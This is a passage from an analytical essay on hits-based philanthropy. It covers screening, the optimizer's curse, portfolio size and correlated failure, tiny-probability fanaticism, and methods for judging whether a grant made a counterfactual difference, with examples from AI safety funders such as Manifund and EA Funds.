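The ranking of the two projects can change if their estimates differ in reliability. Suppose the errors for the more exciting project are twice as widely spread as before, because nobody has tried anything like it, while those for the other project are half as widely spread. The expected values become about 31 for the more exciting project and 59 for the other, so the funder should choose the project with the lower estimate. This is especially a problem for hits-based funders, because they look for ideas with little evidence behind them. Coefficient Giving's preference for lower-risk grants is one way to allow for the curse.

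### When other funders have a screen too

A hit that is easy to recognise will probably attract other funders. But a project they have turned down may have deserved rejection, as Karnofsky warned. Both problems get worse as the other funders get better at choosing.

If another funder were equally good at choosing and made its mistakes independently, it would pass, on average, 4.9 of the seven hits and 9.9 of the 99 other projects that passed the first funder's screen.

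| What other funders have done | Chance that the project is a hit |
|---|---|
| Nobody else has looked at it | 6.6% |
| One other funder liked it | 33% |
| One other funder turned it down | 2.3% |
| Two other funders turned it down | 0.8% |

The projects that both funders like are by far the most promising, but they probably already have money. A project that both have rejected is less likely to be a hit than one picked at random from the original thousand. Real funders talk to one another and share many prejudices, so a second rejection may add little evidence. Still, a funder who sees that nobody else will fund a project should usually become less confident in it.

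The program in Gracia's preprint listed 63 different topics that went on to grow rapidly. The NIH had already named 56 of them in its grants, a median of nearly five years earlier. A funder who relied on the program would have found many growing topics but would seldom have been the first to fund them.

Ordinary grants show the same pull. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decision* explains why the fund gave $50,000 to Ought, a non-profit that tried to apply ideas from AI alignment to real problems. The fund thought Ought had a strong team and an interesting approach, but was short of staff more than money. It gave partly so that Ought would depend less on the two sources that supplied almost all its funding. Such a grant may be sensible, but it is unlikely to turn a failure into a hit.

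Screening can still be useful. In the original example, 6.6% of the projects that passed were hits, compared with 0.3% of those that failed. If ordinary projects are worth nothing, the funder should choose from the projects that passed unless the hits among them keep less than a twentieth as much of their value as the hits that failed. With a screen only as accurate as Khanbayov and Kurban's, the threshold is about a fifth. So if hits that pass keep 5% of their value and hits that fail keep 50%, the funder should still choose from the projects that passed when using the original screen, but from those that failed when using the less accurate one.

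### Trusted specialists

Karnofsky first judges a cause by its importance, its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (how much further work could achieve). He also asks how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded, and how much harm it might do if it were misguided. But he thinks the best opportunities take unusual knowledge to appreciate, so he wants to hire specialists and let them make most of the decisions. In his ideal case, a trusted specialist is excited about someone whose approach few others understand, and the specialist already has thoughtful answers to the obvious objections.

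He would keep the number of decision-makers small, because a compromise among many people is likely to produce a reasonable grant but not an extraordinary one. He also would not require strong evidence or expert agreement. In the terms of the example, he hopes to have a much better screen than anyone else. If a specialist passed 70% of hits and only 2% of other projects, a project the specialist passed would still have about a 10% chance of being a hit even after another funder with the ordinary screen had turned it down.

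There is some evidence that specialists can recognise likely hits in advance. About 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied had scores worse than 50, so the NIH would not normally have funded them. Programme staff had apparently made exceptions for these grants, which earned more citations than their scores would suggest. But the group is small, and staff may make exceptions only in unusually clear cases. In Nigeria, judges who knew local business well had no such success, although they saw only the written plans.

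The greater difficulty is telling a specialist who knows more from one who is merely more enthusiastic. Hits are so rare that it may take years for results to show which is which. Karnofsky accepted that his approach risked creating an echo chamber. He was friends with many of the people whose advice he valued most, and lived with some who shared his interest in effective giving. He thought excluding them would sacrifice too much, so he proposed disclosing such relationships and actively seeking out opposing views. Those precautions help, but five friends who have discussed a project together don't provide five independent opinions. A specialist who brings forward only the most exciting of many proposals is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Karnofsky wrote that hits are probably hard to predict, and that he did not know enough about the philanthropists behind past hits to say much with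 confidence.

Private knowledge may be more reliable when it concerns the other funders. A specialist who can't say whether a project will be a hit may still find out why others haven't funded it. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a manager of the fund guessed that if most of its grantees applied to the much larger Open Philanthropy, many would wait months for an answer or quickly hear that nobody had time to evaluate them. The manager allowed that Open Philanthropy might instead fund a few and reject the rest. If there is an even chance that the other funder never looked at a project, the lack of funding lowers the chance of a hit from 6.6% to 4.6%, rather than to the 2.3% that would apply if the funder had definitely evaluated it.

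McCormick could have applied this test to the pill. The companies' fear of a boycott had no bearing on whether it would work, but she would have had to judge for herself whether Searle was right to doubt that women would take it. A funder could apply the same test to the portable writing assistant. If AI companies refuse to build it because they would lose customers, that is no evidence against it, but if they tried it and found that authors didn't care, the funder should probably not fund it.

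## How many bets a small funder needs

Most grants will fail even if the funder screens them well, so premise 3 also depends on how many grants the funder can afford.

### Twenty grants or three hundred

Suppose each grant has a 1% chance of producing a hit and the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of n grants fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

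If each grant independently has a 1% chance of being a hit, a funder who makes 20 grants has an 18% chance of at least one hit. The funder would need 69 grants for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of grants needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the hit rate.

The hit rate therefore matters as much as the budget. If screening proposals raised it to 6.6%, as in the earlier example, 20 grants would have a 74% chance of including a hit. Tripling the budget without screening would raise the chance only to 45%.

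The number of grants a funder makes doesn't change the expected value of each one, and a funder who cared only about that could be content with a single grant that had a 1% chance of success. But most funders have to show donors some results before the money runs out. They also want to find out whether their approach works, and they can learn almost nothing from one failed grant.

### When projects fail together

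It is optimistic to assume that grants succeed or fail independently. If autonomous agents learn to write good books unaided, the tools for novelists, journalists and screenwriters may all lose their users in the same year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress overtakes every augmentation tool, so that none is a hit, and that otherwise each tool has a 2% chance of being one. The average hit rate is still 1%. With 20 grants, the chance of at least one hit falls only from 18% to 17%. With 299 grants, it falls from 95% to about 50%, and more grants can't raise it above 50%.

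The expected number of hits from 299 grants is about three, whether the projects are independent or linked. Independent projects will usually produce between one and six hits, while linked projects will produce either around six or none.

Several real portfolios show how much this matters. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the author's own grants programme, reports 42 awards from 654 applications. The UK AI Security Institute chose 60 grantees in the first round of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public bodies, companies and philanthropists. Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, gives selected experts budgets to distribute, and its *Where regrantors give* counts 201 projects that have received $5.1 million this way. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds,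 the organisation that ran it. Few of these projects were augmentation tools, and the hit rates below are invented, but the portfolio sizes are realistic.

| Portfolio | Grants or projects | Chance of a hit if independent | Chance of a hit if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 42 | 34% | 29% |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 45% | 35% |
| Manifund's experts | 201 | 87% | 49% |
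| Long-Term Future Fund | 820 | over 99% | 50% |

In describing the stream, Barnett and colleagues are partly claiming that one cause would defeat all the tools, so they don't need to find a separate weakness in each. A funder who gives them an even chance of being right can't escape that shared risk by backing more tools.

It helps to back projects that would fail for different reasons. If the funder made 150 grants in each of two fields, and each field had an independent 50% chance of being a dead end, the chance of at least one hit would be about 73%. But it is hard to find a second field that is really separate. A writing assistant and a coding assistant both depend on people remaining useful at the task. An open file format for manuscripts depends less on this, because publishers who had switched to autonomous agents might still want to change suppliers.

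### When only the best project counts

Sometimes a second success adds nothing. If ten teams each design a file format and publishers adopt only one, the funder's own grantees are substitutes for one another. A simple model of hits-based giving makes this assumption everywhere, counting only the best project in each field. It also assumes that the value V of a project follows an exponential distribution. If the mean is m, the chance that a project is worth more than v is

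P(V > v) = e^(−v/m).

After n grants, the next project has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best so far. If it is, it beats the previous best by m on average, because an exponential distribution has the same average excess above any level. One more grant therefore adds m ÷ (n + 1), and the expected value of the best of n projects is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ m × (ln n + 0.58).

The best of 100 projects is worth 5.2 times the mean, and the best of 10,000 is worth 9.8 times the mean, so making a hundred times as many grants less than doubles the value of the best one.

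Under the model, returns diminish so quickly that a funder should spread money across fields in proportion to their mean values. With 100 grants and three fields whose mean values are 6, 3 and 1, the funder should make 60, 30 and 10 grants respectively. If every project's value counted, all 100 should go to the first field.

This advice depends on the exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed and so practically leaves out the very large successes that hits-based funders hope for. Each increase of m in value makes projects rarer by a factor of about 2.7. Only one project in 22,000 is worth more than ten times the mean, and a project worth a hundred times the mean practically never occurs. The top 1% of projects hold less than 6% of the value. Under the earlier power law with a tail index α of 1.1, the top 1% hold about two thirds of the value, and one project in 2,200 is worth more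 than a hundred times the mean.

Under a power law, the expected value of the best of n projects grows roughly as n^(1/α), a result that *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives. With α at 1.1, going from 100 grants to 10,000 makes the best project about 66 times as valuable. A new best project is just as rare as under the exponential distribution, but it is worth, on average, eleven times the old one. The 10,000th grant therefore adds about two thirds as much as the 100th, compared with about 1% as much under the exponential distribution.

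Returns that diminish this slowly are a reason to concentrate. To get the most from its best projects, the funder should divide its grants among fields in proportion to

(value of a typical project)^(α/(α − 1)).

With α at 1.1, the exponent is 11, so a field whose projects are twice as valuable should get about 2,000 times as many grants, or in practice, all of them. With α at 2, it should get four times as many.

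The formula assumes that the funder knows which field is better. A funder that overrated one of two equally good fields by 10% would make nearly three times as many grants in that field as in the other, and funders' comparisons are seldom accurate to within 10%. This uncertainty and the risk of linked failures together give a better reason to spread grants than the exponential model does.

### What a hundred failures show

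Suppose a funder has made 100 independent grants and none was a hit. The probability of this is 37% if the true hit rate is 1%, 13% if it is 2% and 0.6% if it is 5%. A funder that had thought these three rates equally likely should now give them probabilities of 73%, 26% and 1%. Its expected hit rate falls from 2.7% to 1.3%.

So the hundred failures almost rule out a hit rate of 5% but are quite compatible with a rate of 1%. They are also compatible with a rate of zero, which is the rate of lasting success that the replaceability argument implies. They would be certain if the rate were zero and have a 37% probability if it were 1%, so they favour zero by less than three to one. Defenders of the strategy can truthfully answer that hits are rare. Drago complained that Mechanize's thesis is unfalsifiable, and this reply has the same weakness unless its supporters decide beforehand how much failure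 would change their minds.

They can work this out from the value of the alternative. In the earlier portfolio, a safe grant added 2 units, and a hit that kept 20% of its value of 1,000 added 200. If the other projects add nothing, the strategy breaks even at a hit rate of

2 ÷ 200 = 1%.

With a hit rate of 1%, the probability of 299 failures in a row is 5%. The funder could therefore announce that it will stop after 299 grants without a hit. This rule would rarely end a strategy worth keeping, since with a hit rate of 2% the probability of such a run is only 0.2%.

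More generally, the number of failures needed is about

3 × (counterfactual value of a hit ÷ value of a safe grant).

The more valuable a funder expects its hits to be, the more failures it can have before they count as evidence against the strategy. If a hit added 20,000 units, the strategy would be worthwhile at a hit rate of one in 10,000, and the funder would need about 30,000 failures to test whether it was reaching that rate. No small funder will make that many grants, so a claim about hits of that size needs evidence from outside the funder's own record.

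Besides the number, the funder should say in advance what counts as a hit and how many years a project has to become one. Otherwise it can describe every disappointing grant as unfinished. A small funder also needs a milestone that projects reach sooner and more often than a hit. Suppose an augmentation tool can become a hit only after another company copies one of its features, and the funder expects one grant in ten to get that far within three years. If none of 29 grants leads to a copied feature in that time, that is about as surprising as 299 grants without a hit.

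A losing run is better evidence about what to do next when the failures are linked. In the example with an even chance that AI progress overtakes the whole class, 100 failures raise that chance to 88%. The next grant has only a 0.2% chance of being a hit, down from 1%. The funder should leave the field at that point, even if entering it was reasonable.

### Pooled money and small first cheques

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, when it closed the Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund is a good example of a hits-based funder with little money, although it mainly supports work on AI safety and governance, and a writing assistant would at best belong to the small minority of its grants that deal with other effects of AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund calls its funding "tolerant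 of failure" and expects an "occasional home run" to make up for the rest.

The fund started with about $1 million. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average of roughly $43,000 per grant, that pays for 23 grants, which have a 21% chance of including at least one hit if the hit rate is 1%. At $150,000 per grant, the fund could make only six, and the chance would be 6%. Making 299 grants of average size would cost about $13 million. EA Funds hopes to raise several times the starting sum. It has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and wants people to judge the fund by them. The launch announcement did not include an expected hit rate or specify how many failures would be too many. The early reports could show whether grantees are reaching milestones, but two dozen grants are too few to test whether the hit rate is 1%.

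Small funders can improve their chances of backing a hit by pooling their money. If ten funders make 20 grants each, each funder has an 18% chance of backing a hit. If they pool their money, the joint portfolio of 200 grants has an 87% chance of including at least one. Each funder then has a tenth share in any hit, and the expected number of hits stays the same.

Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money is going into a pool of this sort. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* sets aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, largely through Lightcone Commons. This new platform should distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and by how much. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much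 each is giving away. This should reduce what Manifund (2025) calls "funder chicken", presumably meaning that each funder waits for another to pay. A funder can also follow one unusual specialist, so pooling doesn't have to produce the bland compromises that Karnofsky feared. But if all the funders trust the same few evaluators, they will make the same mistakes, and a project those evaluators dislike will have no other funder to ask.

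A funder can also pay in stages. Suppose a full project costs $50,000 and a $10,000 pilot, like the earlier screen, passes 70% of future hits and 10% of other projects. With $1 million, the funder could pay for 20 full projects, or for about 70 pilots and the completion of those that pass. Starting with pilots raises the chance of completing a hit from 18% to 39%. If the pilots were uninformative and passed 10% of hits and other projects alike, the chance would drop to 7%, because the funder would spend most of its money on pilots and complete only about seven projects.

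The Transformative AI Fund will often pay for only the early stage of a project. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens, and that larger funders rarely make grants that small. The fund's hits will therefore depend on someone else paying for the next stage.

That money may be coming, since EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* shows that this figure has also prompted proposals to spend the money on global health. Manifund estimated total spending on AI safety at roughly $100 million to $500 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, exceeding the organiser's estimate of $10 million to $20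 million.

The larger estimate may be far too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant points out that rich donors have tended to give away 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, whereas Ransohoff assumes about 10%. Scaling her figures down in proportion would leave about $4 billion to $15 billion. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes follow-through on the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate most of their fortunes, as "underwhelming". Even the reduced figures would be large compared with current spending on AI safety, though much of the money would go to other causes.

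More money in a field makes each funder easier to replace. When the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, but several now run large programmes. If 1% of a small fund's grants are hits, and other funders would have paid for 80% of those, only 0.2% of its grants are hits that it made possible. It then needs about 1,500 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one such hit. Funding a project that others would have paid for still frees their money, but this is worth less if they are running out of good projects.

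EA Funds replies that organisations are scarcer than money. On this view, a small early grant lets big donors do more later by helping to start the organisations they will fund. The argument is plausible for a founder who would otherwise take a safe job, but weaker for one who would wait a year for a richer funder. There should be more founders of the second kind as more funds open.

### Chances too small for any portfolio

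At a hit rate of one in a million, a funder would need to make about three million grants to have a 95% chance of a hit. No funder will make that many, so funders will never learn from experience whether such grants were worth making and can justify them only by their expected value.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses the example of a donor with $2,000 to illustrate the problem. The donor can either save one person from malaria with certainty or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the distant future. Expected value favours the research, however small the chance. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks intuition is a poor guide, since people often treat even a 1% risk as though it were zero.

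Wilkinson defends the principle that, however small the probability of winning a prize, a large enough prize makes the gamble better than a modest good for certain. He does not assume that expected value is the right standard. He argues that anyone who rejects the principle must either change their ranking of two gambles when all the stakes grow by the same factor, or let an imperceptible difference in probability outweigh any difference in the prize. He also argues that the alternatives can make today's best choice depend on unrelated events long ago. For example, if there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, the value of helping someone now depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

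The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and too briefly for such bets to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for their own benefit. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so the case for pooling extends to everyone, because if they all take good long shots, some will succeed.

The argument is weaker for augmentation tools because their failures are linked. Suppose Barnett and colleagues are almost certainly right, and there is only a one in a million chance that any such tool can affect where AI ends up. Then funding a million tools does not make success likely, because all of them depend on the same improbable fact. Wilkinson could answer that people are taking unrelated long shots in other fields, but those would improve humanity's overall chances of a success, not this portfolio's.

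Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find a comfortable position. They imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower still, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living even another day. To avoid this, one has to refuse a trade that multiplies the prize for a trivial extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

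The simplest way out is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that an astronomically large benefit with a probability just below the threshold would then count for less than saving one life with a probability just above it. The rule could also make a funder's decisions inconsistent. A grant with a one in 100,000 chance of a hit might fall below the threshold, but 100,000 independent grants of that kind have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The funder would then reject each grant individually but might approve them all together.

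Following expected value also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who will accept a small enough chance of a large enough prize must, on very weak assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good. Such a person must also give up one of two principles that seem almost indisputable. One is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible outcome of the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas think that ignoring long shots and chasing them are both seriously flawed. Tarsney goes further in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), arguing that the intuitions against long shots cannot all be satisfied.

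Funders can assess most niche steering projects without settling this dispute. A team that hopes publishers will adopt its file format, or that rivals will copy its approval step, may have a one in a hundred or one in a thousand chance of success. At those rates, funders who together make several thousand such grants can expect some hits, as long as the projects don't all fail for the same reason.

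Supporters who justify a project by its effect on humanity's whole future are relying on tiny probabilities. Suppose a $50,000 writing assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the model for other companies' products, a 1 in 100 chance, if so, of changing how people use AI in general, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that this change prevents a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The combined probability is 1 in 100 million, and the expected benefit is 80 lives. At the price in Wilkinson's example, the same money would save 25 people from malaria, so the assistant looks like the better grant. If the last chance is 1 in 10,000 instead, the expected benefit is only eight lives, and the malaria charity looks better. Nobody can tell whether that chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so a funder would do better to judge the assistant by what it might do for writers.

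## Judging afterwards whether a hit made the difference

Suppose the writing assistant succeeds. Three large companies copy its approval step, which stops the assistant from changing a manuscript until the author agrees, and the foundation that paid for it lists it as a hit. Even if it was a hit, the grant may not have mattered. The foundation can't find out, because nobody can observe what would have happened in those years without the grant.

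Forgotten failures make this harder. The management researcher Michaël Bikard notes in London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?* that people who study opportunities "observe only successes not failures". For the assistant, the failures include any team that was building a similar approval step and gave up when the first one appeared. Such a team is the best evidence that the assistant was replaceable, but it has little reason to publish anything about its abandoned work.

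The people who do tell the story usually gain from claiming credit. Founders who seem indispensable can raise more money, and so can funders who seem to have discovered them. They may believe what they say. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) cites several studies in which people overestimated their own share of a joint effort and underestimated everyone else's.

### Just above and just below the line

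One way to estimate what would have happened without a grant is to compare projects that barely won one with projects that barely missed. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study US Department of Energy grants to small firms. A first grant of up to $150,000 pays for about nine months of testing, and the winners can then apply for up to $1 million more. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will get money, because a separate office decides that. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be similar, and if they later do differently, the grant is probably the reason.

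The dataset in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) has 428 first-round competitions, with an average of 10.6 applicants and 1.7 awards each.

Winning a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, puts the increase at from 10% to 19%, and also finds that the chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%. These figures can be turned into counterfactual shares. If the grant never cost a firm an investor, then of every 19 winners that raised venture capital, ten would have done so anyway. The share is

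(19 − 10) ÷ 19 = 47%.

For revenue it is 11 ÷ 63, or 17%. So the same grants look almost three times as important by one measure as by the other.

Howell (2019) also finds, in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, that a first grant raised a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, by about 250% and its number of employees by 19%. The much larger second grant doubled patents but had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. Howell concludes in her NBER research summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, that the first grants did not displace private investment on average, though awards did seem to displace it among larger firms that had won many of them. These results are encouraging for funders who make small early grants to new teams.

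Comparing firms just above and just below the funding line is much less informative about a single extreme hit. Suppose a study compared 1,000 firms on each side of the line, and the grant doubled the chance of a hit from 0.5% to 1%. On average, there would be ten hits among the winners and five among the losers. But if the grant had no effect, at least ten of 15 hits would still fall among the winners about 15% of the time. The study could therefore easily miss a doubling of the hit rate, even with more winners than Howell's. Even if researchers were sure of the doubling, about half of the winners' ten hits would have happened without the grant, and the comparison would not show which ones.

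Some methods suited to studying typical firms also hide the extremes. Brown and Howell measure growth in logarithms, so a firm that grows a hundredfold counts only twice as much as one that grows tenfold. Howell also warns that nobody can tie a firm's patents to the research the grant paid for. A firm might use the grant for one project and have its great success with another.

The comparison applies most directly to applicants near the funding line. That matters little at the Department of Energy, where a competition often has only one winner, so the firm just above the line is also the officials' first choice. But in a programme like Astral Codex Ten's, which funded 42 of 654 applicants, it would compare roughly the 42nd choice with the 43rd, and we would learn little from it about a hit that had been the first choice.

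### Two teams, one protein

When two teams reach the same result independently, the second team's work is evidence of what would have happened without the first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for such pairs in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, researchers must deposit it in a public database, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits a structure of the same protein during those months, it has finished the work without seeing the first team's answer. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

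In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme attached to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later. The database released Irvine's version in June and Leiden's in August, and the Leiden researchers noted that the two were essentially identical. Without Irvine, other scientists would have had the structure about two months later. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39. Using citations to measure what Irvine added would therefore mostly count gross value.

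Across all the races, the losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, so scientists give the winner more credit, but far from all of it.

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, searched the life sciences and medicine for simultaneous discoveries. He looked for pairs of papers that later authors consistently cited together, as if they shared the credit, and found 10,927 pairs. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* explains that he also measured how similar the papers in each pair were, for instance in wording and month of publication. The collection is useful for studying what happens when different people have the same idea. But Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that it can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, because the method only picks up papers that others have cited several times.

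Clancy estimates from his reading of the research that, for a typical academic paper, the chance of somebody else making the same discovery at about the same time is 2 to 3%. If the chance stayed at 3% a year, there would be a 54% chance that nobody repeated the discovery within 20 years. At 10% a year, which he thinks possible for an important idea, that falls to 12%. In structural biology, many more teams work on the proteins that look likely to earn citations. Clancy therefore suspects that the discoveries most easily lost are those that turned out to be important but didn't look important beforehand.

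The foundation should therefore ask how promising the approval step looked to other companies when the team started.

A hit may have made some difference even if a rival produced the same thing, because the rival's version might have had less effect. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx used simultaneous discoveries to show that company inventors tend to overlook academic work done far from their field's industrial centres. Reputation also matters. In the races that Hill and Stein studied, a well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. If the second inventor of the approval step was a student unknown to AI companies, those companies might never have copied it.

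### Filing dates and product plans

Few fields have a database like the one for proteins, so an investigator usually has to look for rivals in documents that carry dates. Patent records are the richest source. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applications claimed the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first.

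Clancy discusses a study by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, who collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them involved true simultaneous invention, they would be only about 0.02% of the patents filed over a similar period. But an inventor who learns that someone else filed first often doesn't apply, so the records leave out many of the people who could have replaced the winner.

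The files can reveal more about a single invention. Thomas Edison applied for patents on the quadruplex telegraph, which sent four messages over one wire at once. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Patent Interference Files* record that Henry Nicholson, a Kentucky physician, filed a conflicting application six weeks later, having shown his own system at an exhibition in Cincinnati the year before. These dates show that Edison had a close rival, but not that the world would have had an equally good quadruplex six weeks later without him. To judge that, one would need to know how well Nicholson's system worked and whether Western Union, which ended up with the rights to both, would have put it into service.

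Officials with access to all the documents can still disagree about who invented something first. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, the Commissioner of Patents decided in 1923 that Edwin Armstrong had been first with a radio invention, and an appeal court then decided that it was Lee De Forest. A funder wouldn't need to settle that dispute, because if the two worked independently and were so close that experts couldn't agree who was ahead, neither brought the invention forward by much.

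Software companies rarely publish their plans, but they leave dated code, job advertisements and announcements, and sometimes internal messages that come out in court. To make the search easier, the foundation could, when it makes the grant, list every team it knows to be working on something similar, then check on each once a year. This would take a few hours and identify some of the rivals who give up.

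### Asking the people involved

The simplest method is to ask grantees what they would have done without the money. They know about savings, job offers and other applications that an outsider would probably not find. But they may be poor judges of how replaceable they were, even when they have no reason to flatter themselves.

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to estimate the chance that another team would beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. Only 9% of the scientists who received the survey replied, and perhaps the most worried were the most likely to answer. Still, the average answer from 822 scientists was 27%, nine times the 3% found in the database, even though they were describing their own field. They also expected being beaten to reduce their citations by 59%, nearly three times the actual reduction.

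The scientists made their rivals seem more dangerous than they were. A grantee who hopes for another grant has a reason to do the opposite and say that nobody else would have done the work. A funder can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

The funder would do better to ask each applicant, before deciding, what they will do if turned down. It could later check what the rejected applicants did. Suppose 50 of the rejected applicants had said they would give up, and 20 of those went ahead anyway. If a successful applicant made the same prediction, the funder should put the chance that it was true at about 60%, and perhaps lower for the strongest applicants, who are better placed to find money elsewhere.

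### When either funder would have been enough

Even when we know exactly what would have happened without a grant, it can still be unclear who deserves the credit. Suppose two foundations share the cost of a project worth 100 units, and either would have paid for all of it if the other had refused. Each foundation has a counterfactual value of zero because the project would have gone ahead without it, yet the project would not have happened if both had refused.

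The opposite happens if the project needs money from both foundations. Each can truthfully say that 100 units of good would have been lost without its grant, and in their annual reports the two will claim a total of 200 units from a project worth 100.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the credit in 1953 that always adds up to the right total. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then take the average over every possible order. If either foundation is enough, there are two orders:

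- A arrives first and adds 100, then B adds 0.
- B arrives first and adds 100, then A adds 0.

Each foundation's Shapley value is (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50. If the project needs both foundations, the second to arrive adds all 100 units, so each foundation's average is again 50.

The answer depends on who counts as a contributor. Neither foundation could have done anything without the team that did the work. If the team is included, the three contributors could join in six possible orders. The team's joining makes the project possible in four of them, and each foundation's joining does so in one. The team's Shapley value is therefore 67 and each foundation's is 17. Leaving the team out of the calculation roughly triples each foundation's credit.

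The Shapley value is a good basis for sharing credit or costs, but it can be a bad guide to where to put the next grant. Suppose the first foundation has already committed to funding the project, and the second can either join it or fund another project worth 40 units. Joining would give the second foundation a Shapley value of 50 but add nothing, so it should fund the other project.

Counterfactual value can mislead funders who should be planning together. Suppose the project is worth 100 units and needs both foundations, but each could instead pay for a separate project worth 70. As long as the other stays in, each foundation reasons that leaving would lose 100 units and gain 70, so both stay, and the world gets 100 units instead of 140. They could have seen that the joint project was a poor use of their money by comparing their Shapley values of 50 each with the 70 each could have produced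 separately. So a funder that can't influence the others should decide by counterfactual value, and funders that can still agree on a plan should compare whole plans. In their reports, they can use Shapley values to avoid claiming the same good twice.

It also matters whether a project had one other willing funder or nine. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern that captures this difference. If a committee votes 6 to 5, any one member of the majority could have changed the result. If it votes 10 to 1, four others would have had to switch before any single member could have changed it. A funder with a counterfactual value of zero may still have been valuable as insurance if only one other funder was willing to replace it.

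Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes a small case in which Gavin Leech wanted between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his overview of AI safety research. Two of the experts who make grants for Manifund gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 and other donors $12,000, for a total of $26,000, and the surplus went towards the next year's edition. The later donations alone came to $17,000, the most Leech had asked for, so by simple subtraction the experts' grants made no difference to the update he had proposed. But Open Philanthropy heard about the proposal through Manifund's post, and if the early grants also drew in some of the other donors, part of the $17,000 would not have been given without them.

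### Did Timaeus gain months?

Manifund makes a more ambitious claim about Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. In late 2023 four of Manifund's experts gave the founders a total of $143,200. Timaeus later received much more from others, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson counts the early grants among Manifund's best because they came first, and says they helped bring Timaeus into existence several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, agrees that the team could start "months earlier than we otherwise would have".

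Richardson and Hoogland both have an interest in saying so, since the post invites donors to support Manifund's next round and Hoogland's group depends on grants. But the claim is modest, and Richardson volunteers that the later money would probably have come anyway. Richardson had only recently joined Manifund and describes the post's judgements as low-confidence.

Dated documents could test whether the grants let the research start earlier. The most useful would be the team's other funding applications from 2023 and the dates of the replies, which would show when the next money could have arrived. It would also help to know what the founders were living on and whether they had already begun the research unpaid. If they would have worked on it full time regardless, the grants gave them comfort and security but saved little time. An earlier start also matters only if it led to earlier results.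 If the first papers had to wait for computing power or a new colleague who would have arrived in 2024 anyway, starting earlier did not bring them out sooner.

The time between Manifund's payment and the next one could also understate the gain. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in securing the later money. If so, that money would have come even later without Manifund, or not at all.

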